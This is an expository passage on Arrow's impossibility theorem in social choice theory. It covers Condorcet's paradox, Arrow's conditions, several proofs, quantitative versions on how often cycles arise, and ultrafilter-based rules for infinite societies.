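# Arrow's impossibility theorem, its conditions and the ways around it

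## What did Arrow ask of a rule for collective choice?

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. The American economist Kenneth Arrow worked it out as a graduate student and published it in a 1950 article and a 1951 book. It concerns rules that take each person's ranking of some alternatives and return one ranking for the group. Arrow set a few conditions for such a rule, none of which looks demanding by itself, and proved that no rule meets all of them if there are three or more alternatives.

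The trouble is older than the theorem. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described it in 1785, and three people are enough to produce it:

- Person 1 ranks A first, B second, C third (ABC).
- Person 2 ranks B first, C second, A third (BCA).
- Person 3 ranks C first, A second, B third (CAB).

Suppose they vote on the alternatives two at a time. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. If the group's preferences worked like a person's, A would beat C. But persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C wins that vote two to one. The result is a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers another alternative to whichever one the group chooses.

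Each person in the example has a coherent ranking, and the incoherence appears only when the votes are combined. Arrow opened his 1950 article, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, with the same profile, using disarmament, cold war and hot war as the alternatives. He thought Congress had recently produced a real case over federal aid to schools, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

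Is this defect specific to majority voting, or is it more general? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Condorcet and his successors studied the properties of particular voting procedures. Arrow instead started with properties one might want and asked which procedures have them.

### Rankings, profiles and rules

An alternative is anything the group might rank or choose, such as a candidate or a policy. In Arrow's own setting, it is a "social state", a full description of who has which goods, who does what work and what the community does collectively. People may rank social states on any grounds, such as their own consumption or how equal incomes are. Arrow did not exclude preferences about other people's lives, because deciding which preferences count is already a value judgment.

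The notation x R y means "x ranks at least as high as y". The relation R is a weak ordering if it is connected, meaning that for any x and y, either x R y or y R x or both, and transitive, meaning that if x R y and y R z, then x R z. The ordering is called weak because it allows ties, in which both x R y and y R x hold. Strict preference, written x P y, means that x R y holds and y R x does not. In Condorcet's example, the group has no ranking in the sense that the majority relation is connected but not transitive.

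A profile is a list (R₁, …, Rₙ) with one weak ordering for each of the n people. An aggregation rule is a function f that takes each profile in its domain to a collective preference relation R. Pairwise majority rule is one such function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* defines it so that x R y holds exactly when at least as many people weakly prefer x to y as weakly prefer y to x.

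The people and the alternatives stay fixed while the preferences vary. The group has to adopt its rule before it knows what anybody prefers, much as it would adopt a constitution. Because a rule covers many profiles, a condition can also compare the rule's results at two different profiles, as one of Arrow's conditions does.

### The five conditions

In their modern form, with X as the set of alternatives, the conditions are:

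- Unrestricted domain: the domain of f includes every possible list of n weak orderings of X.
- Social ordering: for every profile in the domain, f(R₁, …, Rₙ) is a weak ordering of X.
- Weak Pareto: for every profile in the domain and all x and y, if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): for all x and y and any two profiles in the domain, if each person ranks x against y the same way in both profiles, then so does the group.
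- Non-dictatorship: there is no person d such that, for every profile in the domain and all x and y, x P_d y implies x P y.

Unrestricted domain means that the rule must give a result for every possible profile. Three alternatives have 13 weak orderings: six with no ties, three with a tie at the top, three with a tie at the bottom, and one with everything tied. Three people can therefore produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. If a rule may assign any of the 13 orderings to each profile, there are 13 to the power 2,197 possible rules, a number with 2,448 digits, so nobody could settle the matter by trying them one after another. Arrow imposed the condition because a rule designed without knowing people's tastes has to work for all of them. The condition can be out of place when we do know something about those tastes. For example, if people are dividing a pie and each is known to care only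 about the size of his own slice, there is no point in asking what the rule would do if they preferred smaller slices.

Social ordering rules out cycles. Arrow built it into his definition of a "social welfare function", his name for an aggregation rule whose output is always a weak ordering. Later writers stated it as a separate condition, which makes it easier to ask what happens without it. Arrow pictured a community that orders all the alternatives once and then, on each occasion, takes the highest one available, but a cycle has no highest member. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this transfers a standard of individual rationality to a group. Arrow afterwards gave a different defence, that the final choice should not depend on the path the group takes to it. Under the majority cycle it does, because if the group votes on two alternatives and then puts the winner up against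 the third, it ends with C when it starts with A against B, and with A when it starts with B against C.

Weak Pareto requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever every member strictly prefers it. Arrow called this "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". The condition does not apply if even one person dissents or is indifferent.

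IIA means that the group's ranking of A against C depends only on how each person ranks A against C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a second profile, BAC, CAB, BCA. B has moved in all three rankings from Condorcet's profile, yet person 1 still prefers A to C, and persons 2 and 3 still prefer C to A. A rule that satisfies IIA must therefore rank A against C the same way at both profiles.

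Non-dictatorship is weaker than it sounds. It requires only that there be no person whose every strict preference is also the group's, whatever the others prefer. Influence need not be equal, and some people may have none. Even under a dictator, other people can decide matters on which the dictator is indifferent. The definition also doesn't involve power. The encyclopedia entry describes an imaginary committee of three that decides by majority. One member, Zelig, always copies the ranking of whoever sits closest to him, so he is always on the winning side. He therefore counts as a dictator on that narrow range of profiles, although he only follows. Unrestricted domain removes most of the oddity because it includes profiles where the dictator disagrees with everyone else, and he has to prevail there too.

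### The theorem, and four rules that fall short of it

If there are at least three alternatives and the group is finite with at least two people, no aggregation rule satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship together.

The theorem requires at least two people because, in a group of one, weak Pareto makes the only member a dictator. The proof also relies on the group being finite.

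Four simple rules help show where the conflict lies. The first, pairwise majority, is already familiar. Under the Borda count, each alternative scores points for its position in each person's ranking, and the totals determine the collective ranking. A fixed dictatorship copies the ranking of one named person. A constant ranking is the same whatever anyone prefers, as if a religious code had fixed it. Arrow associated this last case with Plato's idea of a social good that exists independently of what people want.

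| Rule | Unrestricted domain | Social ordering | Weak Pareto | IIA | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| Borda count | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Fixed dictator | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Constant ranking | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |

Majority rule fails social ordering at Condorcet's profile. The Borda count fails IIA because the points that separate two alternatives depend on where people place the others. The constant ranking fails weak Pareto when everybody prefers y to x but the fixed list does not rank y above x. It has no dictator, though, because any person's preferences can contradict the list.

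The table has no rule that violates only unrestricted domain, but majority rule does so if it is left undefined wherever its result would not be a weak ordering. Any four of the five conditions are therefore compatible, so the impossibility does not come from a single absurd condition.

### Why two alternatives cause no trouble

With only two alternatives, the five conditions no longer conflict, because majority rule meets them all. It always gives a weak ordering, since a cycle needs at least three alternatives. IIA holds trivially because there is no third alternative for the ranking to depend on.

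It can claim more than that. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that on two alternatives it is the only rule with four attractive properties. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the argument compactly. Record each person as +1 for preferring x, −1 for preferring y and 0 for indifference, and let the group's result take the same three values. May's conditions are that the rule be

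- decisive: it gives exactly one result for every list of votes;
- egalitarian: swapping votes between people changes nothing;
- neutral: reversing every vote reverses the result;
- positively responsive: if the result is a tie or a win for x, and one person moves towards x, the result becomes a win for x.

Because the rule is egalitarian, only the numbers of +1s, 0s and −1s matter. Suppose x wins when there are as many +1s as −1s. If all the votes are reversed, y must win by neutrality. But the numbers haven't changed, so x must still win, which is a contradiction. An even split must therefore be a tie. If the margin for x then grows one step at a time, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for x at the first step and keeps it a win at each later one. By neutrality the same holds for y, so the rule must be majority rule.

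May's conditions are stricter than Arrow's. For example, a rule that requires x to get more than twice as many votes as y to win is not neutral, so it violates May's conditions, but it satisfies all of Arrow's when there are only two alternatives.

May believed that his result extended beyond two alternatives, because a group's choices could be built up from its preferences over pairs. In a reply quoted by Hansen, Arrow said that this holds only if the group's preferences are transitive. If a group chooses x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {z, x}, those choices don't determine what it should choose from all three. Arrow added that with more than two alternatives, many methods meet May's conditions, including plurality voting and rank-order scoring.

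### The versions of 1951 and 1963

Arrow's original theorem, in the article and the 1951 book, had two other conditions in place of the Pareto condition that textbooks now use. Positive association required that if the group prefers x to y, and x then rises or stays put in everyone's ranking while nothing else changes, the group still prefers x to y. Citizens' sovereignty ruled out "imposed" rules. A rule is imposed if, for some pair x and y, the group can never prefer y to x whatever its members think.

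Positive association and citizens' sovereignty, together with IIA, imply weak Pareto, which Arrow proved as a first step. Citizens' sovereignty guarantees that the group prefers x to y at some profile. If x then moves to the top of everyone's ranking, positive association ensures that the group still prefers x to y. Everyone now prefers x to y, so IIA requires the group to prefer x to y at every other profile where everyone does. Assuming weak Pareto from the start shortens the proof and extends the theorem to rules that sometimes respond perversely to a change in someone's ranking.

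Arrow's condition on the domain had a more serious problem. It required only that people be free to order some three alternatives in any way, and in 1957 Julian Blau showed that this is not enough for the theorem to hold. Eichinger (2009) reconstructs his counterexample in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, a set of slides named after Arrow's article. There are at least three people, one of them called Glutton, and four alternatives, a, b, c and d. Everyone ranks d either first or last. Whenever Glutton ranks d first, all the others rank it last, and vice versa. The rule follows Glutton on a, b and c, and the others on d. People can order a, b and c as they please, and the rule meets all of Arrow's original conditions. Glutton is not a dictator over the whole set, because he always loses on d.

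The repair was to require the rule to give a result for every logically possible profile. The second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (Arrow, 1963) left the original text unchanged and added a chapter of notes that restated the conditions and gave a simpler proof. The modern formulation derives from that chapter.

### Value judgments, and why only rankings

People often call the conditions axioms, which can mislead because an axiom of logic is supposed to be more or less beyond doubt. Arrow wrote that his conditions "are of course value judgments and could be called into question". He meant them to express two doctrines, that the citizens' wishes should determine the social choice and that the choice should be rational. The theorem proves that the conditions conflict, but it does not show which to give up. In 1950 Arrow wanted to keep everything except the wide domain, and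 he conceded in a footnote that collective rationality was the only other part that seemed to him at all in dispute.

Arrow also imposed a restriction outside the list of five. A profile contains only rankings, so it doesn't distinguish a person who barely prefers x to y from one who strongly prefers x. Earlier welfare economists, including Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou, had added up people's utilities. Eichinger recounts that from the 1930s on, critics attacked in particular the assumption that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Arrow agreed with the critics, writing in his book that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to the utility of another.

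According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument depends more on whether we can compare people's preferences than on whether we can measure them. Even if we could measure exactly how strongly each person feels, we would still not know how strong one person's preference for x must be to outweigh another's preference for y, and an aggregation rule could not use the measurements without that. Arrow made this dependence on comparison explicit when he restated his result to say that, if interpersonal comparisons of utility are excluded, every satisfactory method that works for a wide range of individual rankings is either imposed or dictatorial.

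## Why does every rule that meets the other conditions have a dictator?

Equivalently, Arrow's theorem says that any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and IIA has a dictator. According to *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024), most proofs take one of two routes. Arrow's 1963 proof starts with a group that always gets its way and shrinks it until one person is left. Other proofs look for a person whose vote tips the result and show that this person must be a dictator.

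### Decisive coalitions

A coalition is any group of people. It is decisive for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever every member strictly prefers A to B, whatever anyone else prefers. A coalition that is decisive for every pair is called decisive, so a dictator is a decisive coalition with one member.

The proof also needs a weaker property. A coalition overrides the others on A over B if A comes out above B whenever all its members strictly prefer A to B and everyone else strictly prefers B to A. The proof has to show that a coalition that wins against united opposition also wins against divided opposition, because Arrow's conditions do not explicitly require that extra support never hurt an alternative.

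If a coalition gets A ranked above B at one profile where everyone else prefers B to A, IIA requires the same result at every other profile where voters are divided the same way over A and B. A single profile is therefore enough to show that the coalition can override everyone else on that pair.

Abramsky (2014), in *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory*, writes out the whole argument. Its first part can be shortened slightly, as follows.

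### From one pair to every pair

Suppose coalition G overrides the others on A over B, and let C be any third alternative. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule gives a result for this profile (any further alternatives can go at the bottom):

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | A, then B, then C |
| Everyone else | B first, with A and C below it in any order |

The collective ranking puts A above B because G overrides the others on that pair. It puts B above C by weak Pareto, because everyone prefers B to C. It must then put A above C, because social ordering requires transitivity.

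The people outside G could rank A and C in any order or tie them. By IIA, the position of B doesn't affect society's ranking of A and C. So society ranks A above C whenever everyone in G does. G's narrow power over one pair has therefore made it decisive for another, A over C.

A second profile does the same for the other member of the pair:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | C, then A, then B |
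| Everyone else | A last, with B and C above it in any order |

Everyone prefers C to A, so the rule ranks C above A. G's preference for A over B overrides the others', so the rule ranks A above B. Therefore the rule ranks C above B, and G is decisive for C over B.

A third alternative can therefore replace either member of the pair, and G is decisive for the new pair. Replacing A with B in "A over C" gives B over C, and replacing B with A in "C over B" gives C over A. Replacing C with A in "B over C" then gives B over A. Replacing C with B in "A over C" makes G fully decisive for A over B, the original pair. This covers all six ordered pairs, and the same replacements extend the result to any further alternatives, so a coalition that overrides the others on one pair is decisive for every pair.

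### Splitting a decisive coalition

Now suppose G is decisive and has at least two members. Divide it into two non-empty parts, H and K, and consider this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| H | A, B, C |
| K | B, C, A |
| Everyone else, if there is anyone | C, A, B |

This is Condorcet's profile, with groups in place of the three voters. Everyone in G prefers B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. The rule must also compare A with C, and there are two possibilities.

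- A comes out above C. Only H prefers A to C, and everyone else prefers C to A. So H overrides the others on A over C, and H is decisive.
- A does not come out above C. Then C ranks at least as high as A, and since B is above C, B must be above A. Only K prefers B to A, so K overrides the others on B over A, and K is decisive.

Either way, part of G is already decisive without the rest.

Weak Pareto makes the whole society a decisive coalition. Every decisive coalition with two or more members contains a smaller decisive one. With a finite number of people, repeatedly choosing a smaller decisive coalition eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

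### The proof with three people

We start with all three people, who are decisive together by weak Pareto. We then separate person 1 from persons 2 and 3, giving person 1 the ranking ABC and the other two BCA. Everyone prefers B to C, so the rule puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, person 1 has prevailed against the other two and is the dictator.

If it does not, B must come out above A, and persons 2 and 3 are decisive together. We can split them as well by giving person 1 the ranking CAB, person 2 ABC and person 3 BCA. Persons 2 and 3 agree on B over C, so B comes out above C. If A also comes out above C, only person 2 wanted that. Otherwise B comes out above A, and only person 3 wanted that. So either person 2 or person 3 is the dictator.

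Prevailing against everyone else on one pair of options can give a person control of every pair. Suppose person 1 has prevailed on A over C against the other two people. Let person 1 rank the options ACB, from best to worst, while the others rank them CBA. The rule puts A above C because person 1 prevails on that pair, and C above B because everyone prefers C to B. It must then put A above B, although two of the three people prefer B to A. By IIA, this result stays the same if the others move C elsewhere in their rankings.

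### What each condition contributes

| Condition | Its work in the proof | Where a rule without it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Supplies every profile the proof needs | The profile that would extend or split a coalition's power may never arise |
| Social ordering | Derives a third collective preference from two others | Majority rule returns a cycle at the splitting profile |
| Weak Pareto | Makes the whole society decisive, and ranks the third alternative when a coalition's power spreads | Under a constant ranking, no coalition is decisive for every pair |
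| IIA | Turns a result at one profile into power at every profile with the same division | Under the Borda count, a coalition can win at one profile and not at another |

The Borda count shows why the proof needs IIA. Suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 have the rankings ABC, BCA and BCA. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B beats A by five points to two. If person 1 changes to ACB and the others change to BAC, everyone still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but A and B now tie with four points each. Persons 2 and 3 no longer get B ranked above A, so the first result doesn't show that they are decisive.

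Unrestricted domain is a stronger condition than the proof needs. No step requires a particular ranking of more than three alternatives, so Abramsky requires only that people be free to rank every set of three as they please. Blau's example showed that freedom to rank just one set of three is not enough. In that example, Glutton decides everything among a, b and c. To extend his power to a over d, the proof would need a profile in which he ranks a, b, d in that order while everyone else ranks b above both a and d. The example excludes that profile because whenever Glutton puts d last, all the others put it first.

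The proof also needs a stronger form of social ordering in one step than in the other. Spreading a coalition's power to new pairs requires only strict collective preferences to be transitive. Splitting a coalition requires transitivity to cover ties as well, because in the second case C may only tie with A. If society's ties can be intransitive, a coalition of several people can stay decisive without any of them being a dictator.

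Finally, the splitting is guaranteed to end only if the number of people is finite. The decisive coalitions form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter, and with infinitely many people, an ultrafilter need not include a coalition of just one person.

### The person who tips the result

The second proof goes back to Salvador Barberà in 1980, and John Geanakoplos gave a well-known version of it in 2005. It starts with everyone ranking some alternative B last, so B is also last in the collective ranking. B then moves from the bottom to the top of each person's ranking, one person at a time. Once everyone ranks B first, it must be first in the collective ranking.

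The collective ranking always puts B first or last. Suppose instead that at some stage it put A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Everyone who does not already prefer C to A could then move C above A without changing how they compare B with either, because B is first or last in every individual ranking. By IIA, the collective comparisons with B would stay the same, so by transitivity A would still rank at least as high as C. But everyone would now prefer C to A, so weak Pareto requires C to rank above A, which is a contradiction. So B must jump from last to first in the collective ranking when one particular person, called the pivotal voter, moves it.

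He also decides between A and C. Suppose he ranks A first, B second and C third. Everyone who moved B before him still ranks it first, everyone after him still ranks it last, and these other voters order A and C however they like. The votes on A against B are the same as just before his move, so the group ranks A above B. The votes on B against C are the same as just after his move, so the group ranks B above C. The group therefore ranks A above C, however the others rank those two.

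To cover pairs that include B, we can repeat the argument with C as the alternative that moves. This shows that some voter decides between A and B. That voter must be the first pivotal voter, because he reversed the collective ranking of A and B by changing his own ranking, which would be impossible if somebody else dictated the result. The same reasoning covers the remaining pairs.

Barberà's own main step was slightly different. According to *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009), he showed that if two different people can each change the collective ranking of a different pair of alternatives, some profile produces an irrational collective result. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) uses this in a proof a few lines long, which assumes there are no ties.

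Suppose each person answers three questions: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is C better than A? Nobody with a coherent ranking gives the same answer to all three. Suppose also that, when the others give certain answers, person 1 can decide the collective answer to the first question and person 2 can decide the second. With those answers from the others held fixed, let person 1 answer the third question with the opposite of his answer to the second, and let everyone else answer it with the opposite of their answer to the first. Then no one gives three identical answers, however person 1 answers the first question and person 2 the second. The collective answer to the third question is now fixed, and the two of them can make the other two collective answers match it, which produces a cycle.

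For majority rule among three people, the recipe can produce BAC, ACB and CBA, which are Condorcet's three rankings reversed. So if a rule never cycles, the same person must be the only one who can change the result for each pair. Weak Pareto ensures that either option in a pair can win and that the one he prefers does, so he is a dictator.

### Proofs that start from the cycle

The usual proofs assume that the collective ranking is always coherent and derive a dictator. D'Antoni instead assumed that there is no dictator and derived the incoherence. For any non-dictatorial rule that meets the other conditions, D'Antoni gives a simple procedure for finding a profile that produces a contradiction, just as Condorcet found one for majority rule. D'Antoni's proof covers strict rankings, and *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025)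 extends it to rankings with ties.

The central idea is to take a winning coalition that is as small as possible, in the sense that no part of it would win alone. They first show that in a rule without cycles, strict individual preferences never produce a collective tie and the same coalitions win on every pair. They also show that a winning coalition of one would be a dictator. So the smallest winning coalition has at least two members and can be divided into H and K:

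| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| H | A, B, C |
| Everyone outside the coalition | B, C, A |
| K | C, A, B |

H and K together can make the rule rank A above B. Only K ranks C above B, and K cannot win alone, so the rule ranks B above C. Only H ranks A above C, and H cannot win alone either, so the rule ranks C above A. In Condorcet's example, H is person 1, K is person 3, and everyone else is person 2.

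This also explains why the voting paradox is not limited to majority rule. Even if coalitions other than majorities win under a rule, its smallest winning coalition still divides in the same way. Livson and Prokopenko also prove a stronger result than Arrow's theorem, that some profile gives a cycle through all the alternatives. With four candidates, a cycle among three could still leave the fourth ahead of everyone, but in a cycle through all four, nobody can be ranked first, second, third or last.

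Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, restated this version in terms of surfaces such as the Klein bottle, which has no consistent distinction between clockwise and anticlockwise. They present this as a reformulation of the theorem, not an independent proof.

### Proofs checked by computer

The argument is short enough to check by hand, but computers have checked it too. In 2009 Tobias Nipkow formalised two of Geanakoplos's proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from stated rules). Freek Wiedijk formalised one in Mizar, another proof assistant.

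Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin used a computer differently in the same year. They proved by induction that if a rule could meet all the conditions with more people or alternatives, one could also meet them with two people and three alternatives. A program then verified that no such rule exists in the small case, which has only 36 profiles if nobody ranks two alternatives equally.

### How often does the conflict appear?

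All these proofs show that a bad profile exists, but such profiles might be extremely rare. Three alternatives have six rankings without ties, so n people have 6ⁿ possible profiles. With ten people, the theorem guarantees only one failure among about 60 million profiles. It leaves open whether a rule for a large electorate could avoid dictatorship and still almost never cycle.

The quantitative versions of the theorem assume that each person independently has one of the strict rankings, all equally likely. Under majority rule with three people and three alternatives, 12 of the 216 profiles (5.6 percent) give a cycle. According to Mossel's 2020 lecture notes, this share approaches 8.8 percent as the number of people grows.

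Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-Theoretic Perspective on the Condorcet Paradox and Arrow's Theorem*, gave a formula that covers other rules. In the simplest case, the rule treats all three pairs alike, and reversing every vote reverses the result. Count a "yes" to each of the three questions about A, B and C as +1 and a "no" as −1. Let r be the average product of the collective answers to two of the questions. Then

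probability of a cycle = (1 + 3r) / 4.

A single random ranking has r = −1/3. A dictatorship copies one voter's ranking, so it has the same r and never produces a cycle. For majority rule in a large electorate, r is about −0.22, so cycles sometimes occur.

Only a dictatorship can reach −1/3. Any rule in this special case can be written as a weighted sum of single votes and products of several people's votes, with squared weights that add up to 1. A product of k votes contributes its squared weight times (−1/3)ᵏ to r. Because reversing every vote reverses the result, k must be odd, so the possible factors are −1/3, −1/27 and so on. Therefore r can equal −1/3 only if all the weight is on single votes. But a weighted sum of single votes that always equals +1 or −1 can contain only one of them, so one person's vote determines the result. Weak Pareto ensures that the rule follows that vote rather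 than reversing it. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem via Kalai's Fourier Analysis* is a formal version of this argument for a proof library, and it covers only this special case.

Kalai proved that a rule that rarely produces cycles must be close to a dictatorship. If the rule is equally likely to rank each pair of alternatives either way, and the probability of a cycle is below ε, then the rule differs from some dictatorship with probability less than Kε, for a fixed constant K. The dictatorship may be reversed, meaning that the collective ranking is one person's ranking turned upside down.

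Rules that favour some alternatives are harder to deal with, because a rule can avoid cycles by almost always putting the same candidate first. Mossel therefore worked out which rules satisfy IIA and never produce cycles, without requiring weak Pareto. These rules divide the alternatives into blocks and always rank the blocks in the same order. Within each block of three or more alternatives, the order is one person's ranking or its reverse, while a block of two may use any rule, including majority vote.

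He proved in 2009 that a rule satisfying IIA must nearly coincide with a member of this family if it very rarely produces cycles. Suppose there are three alternatives, each alternative in a pair beats the other with probability at least ε, and the rule differs from each dictatorship with probability at least ε. Then the probability of a cycle is at least some positive δ that depends on ε but not on the number of people.

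Mossel's δ is exp(−C/ε²¹), with C a constant, which is tiny even at ε = 0.1. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, replaced it with a constant times ε³ and proved that this is close to the best possible dependence on ε. Keller also says that the constant is extremely low and probably far from the best possible. So these theorems show that the share of cycles can't shrink toward zero as the electorate grows, but they give little information about its size.

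Mossel reports that majority rule gives the fewest cycles among rules under which each pair is equally likely to go either way and nobody has much influence. For large electorates, the minimum cycle rate for such rules is therefore roughly 8.8 percent.

That percentage still depends on people ranking the alternatives at random. Mossel extends his theorem to other distributions, as long as people vote independently, every ranking has some chance, and each ranking is as likely as its reverse. An electorate that leans towards one candidate does not meet the last condition, and Mossel notes that cycles seem more likely without such a bias.

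## Does the impossibility hold for infinitely many people?

Arrow's theorem holds only for finite groups. Some rules for infinite groups meet all five conditions, but they are strange, and it is debatable whether they offer a real way around the theorem. Their structure is easier to see if we consider all of a rule's decisive coalitions together, instead of shrinking one of them until only a dictator is left.

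### The family of decisive coalitions

Take any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and IIA, for a group of any size. Its decisive coalitions have four properties:

- The whole society is decisive, and the empty coalition is not.
- A decisive coalition stays decisive when more people join it.
- The people who belong to both of two decisive coalitions are themselves a decisive coalition.
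- For every coalition, either it or everyone outside it is decisive.

A family of sets with these properties is an ultrafilter. Konieczny (2013), in *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory*, gives a shorter equivalent definition: however we divide the society into three groups, exactly one belongs to the family. The same then holds for any finite number of groups.

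Three people can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one. The four that include person 1 are an ultrafilter, and they are the decisive coalitions when person 1 is the dictator. The four coalitions with at least two members, which win under majority rule, are not an ultrafilter. Persons 1 and 2 can win together, and so can persons 1 and 3, but the only person in both pairs, person 1, can't win alone. A family that contains only the whole society is not an ultrafilter either, because when person 1 disagrees with the other two, neither side is in it.

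Weak Pareto makes the whole society decisive. The empty coalition cannot be decisive, because the rule would then put A above B even when everyone preferred B. A decisive coalition stays decisive when members are added, because if everyone in the larger coalition prefers A to B, so does everyone in the smaller one. The either-or property follows from applying the splitting step of the finite proof to the whole society.

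That leaves the overlap of two decisive coalitions, G and H. Eastaugh (2024), in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, uses this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | C, A, B |
| In G only | A, B, C |
| In H only | B, C, A |
| In neither | B, A, C |

Everyone in G prefers A to B, and everyone in H prefers C to A, so the rule must rank C above A and A above B. It therefore ranks C above B, though only the people in both coalitions prefer C to B. They have prevailed against everyone else, so they are decisive. At least one person must be in both coalitions, since otherwise the rule would rank C above B when everyone prefers B to C.

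Arrow's theorem follows quickly. Suppose no single person is decisive. Then "everyone except person 1" is decisive, and so is "everyone except person 2", so "everyone except persons 1 and 2" is decisive too. Continuing through a finite society leaves a decisive coalition with no members, which is impossible. In an infinite society the argument never reaches this contradiction, because infinitely many people remain after any finite number of steps.

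### Fishburn's rule

We can number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The coalitions that leave out only finitely many people together have the first three properties of an ultrafilter. They lack the fourth because the odd-numbered people and the even-numbered people each leave out infinitely many, so neither group is included. To get an ultrafilter, we have to add one coalition from every such pair without breaking the other properties. An ultrafilter built this way is called free, which means it contains no one-person coalition, and hence no finite one. According to *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (Menon, 2016), the natural numbers have 2 to the power 2^ℵ₀ free ultrafilters (ℵ₀ is the number of natural numbers), more than there are real numbers.

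Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that Arrow's conditions are compatible in any infinite society with finitely many alternatives. Eastaugh notes that Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published a proof. Any free ultrafilter on the set of people gives such a rule, under which society ranks x at least as high as y exactly when the set of people who do so belongs to the ultrafilter.

The relation is connected because, for any x and y, the people who rank x at least as high as y and those who rank y at least as high as x together make up the whole society, so at least one of the two coalitions is in the ultrafilter. It is transitive because anyone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. Weak Pareto holds because the whole society is in the ultrafilter and the empty coalition is not. IIA holds because the definition uses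 only people's rankings of x and y. Nobody is a dictator, because each person loses when everyone else has the opposite preference.

With three alternatives, people can hold 13 different rankings, so any profile divides society into at most 13 groups. Exactly one of these groups is decisive, and its ranking becomes the collective ranking. For example, suppose people 1, 4, 7 and so on rank the alternatives ABC, people 2, 5, 8 and so on rank them BCA, and the rest rank them CAB. This is an infinite version of Condorcet's profile, but the rule returns one of the three rankings instead of a cycle.

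Such a rule avoids dictatorship by giving no individual or finite group any influence. A million people could all change their minds and the collective ranking would stay the same. Eastaugh shows that this is unavoidable, because any non-dictatorial rule that satisfies the other conditions must side with every coalition that includes all but finitely many people.

Large groups can also receive unequal treatment. Either the odd-numbered people are decisive or the even-numbered people are. Suppose the odd-numbered people are. If each of them swaps rankings with the next person (1 with 2, 3 with 4), the rule still follows the odd-numbered people, although only the numbering distinguishes the two groups. Eastaugh mentions this arbitrariness as a known concern about Fishburn's theorem.

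### Invisible dictators

Kirman and Sondermann (1972) made a more famous objection in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*. If we divide the numbered people into a thousand groups by the last three digits of their numbers, exactly one group is decisive. That group, one person in every thousand, can settle any question on which its members agree, even if everyone else disagrees. If we use the last six digits, one in a million is enough. The membership of these groups is fixed in advance, regardless of anyone's preferences.

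The general version concerns an atomless society, such as the points of a line segment. In an atomless society, we can measure the size of coalitions and can always divide a coalition of positive size into smaller ones of positive size. Such a society has decisive coalitions as small as we like. If we strengthen non-dictatorship to require a minimum size for decisive coalitions, the impossibility returns.

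The shrinking coalitions converge on a point that isn't a person. Menon describes this point using the Stone–Čech compactification, which adds one extra point to the set of people for each free ultrafilter. With finitely many alternatives, every profile determines exactly one ranking for each extra point. The point for the rule's own ultrafilter is the "invisible dictator", because society ranks one alternative above another whenever that point's ranking does.

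Fishburn's escape is still logically valid despite this objection. The invisible dictator is not a member of the society, and Arrow's condition concerns only members. No one in a tiny decisive coalition has power of his own either, since the coalition would remain decisive without him. But the objection suggests that Arrow's condition is too weak for infinite societies. Someone who minds one person overriding everybody else will probably also mind a fixed one-millionth of the population doing so.

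### What could an infinite society stand for?

How much this matters depends on what the infinite society represents. Economists often use infinite societies to model very large finite ones. For that purpose, Fishburn's result is misleading and the invisible dictator is a better guide, because the theorem implies that every finite society has a real dictator, however large the society is.

An infinite society could also consist of all future generations. Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, gives the example of a government choosing between policies that will affect them. If there is no last generation and each one is finite, this society is infinite. But Fishburn's rule ignores any finite number of people, so it gives no weight to anyone alive now or born in the next million years, which seems unfair to them.

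Mihara's other interpretation needs only finitely many people. Suppose an agency asks some experts how it should regulate a new drug. They are uncertain about facts such as how many deaths an unrestrictive policy would cause over the next decade, and there are infinitely many possible states of the world. Each expert says what she would prefer in each state, and the rule treats "expert 1 in state 5" as a separate individual. The experts don't have to estimate probabilities, and nobody has to compare the strength of preferences across states.

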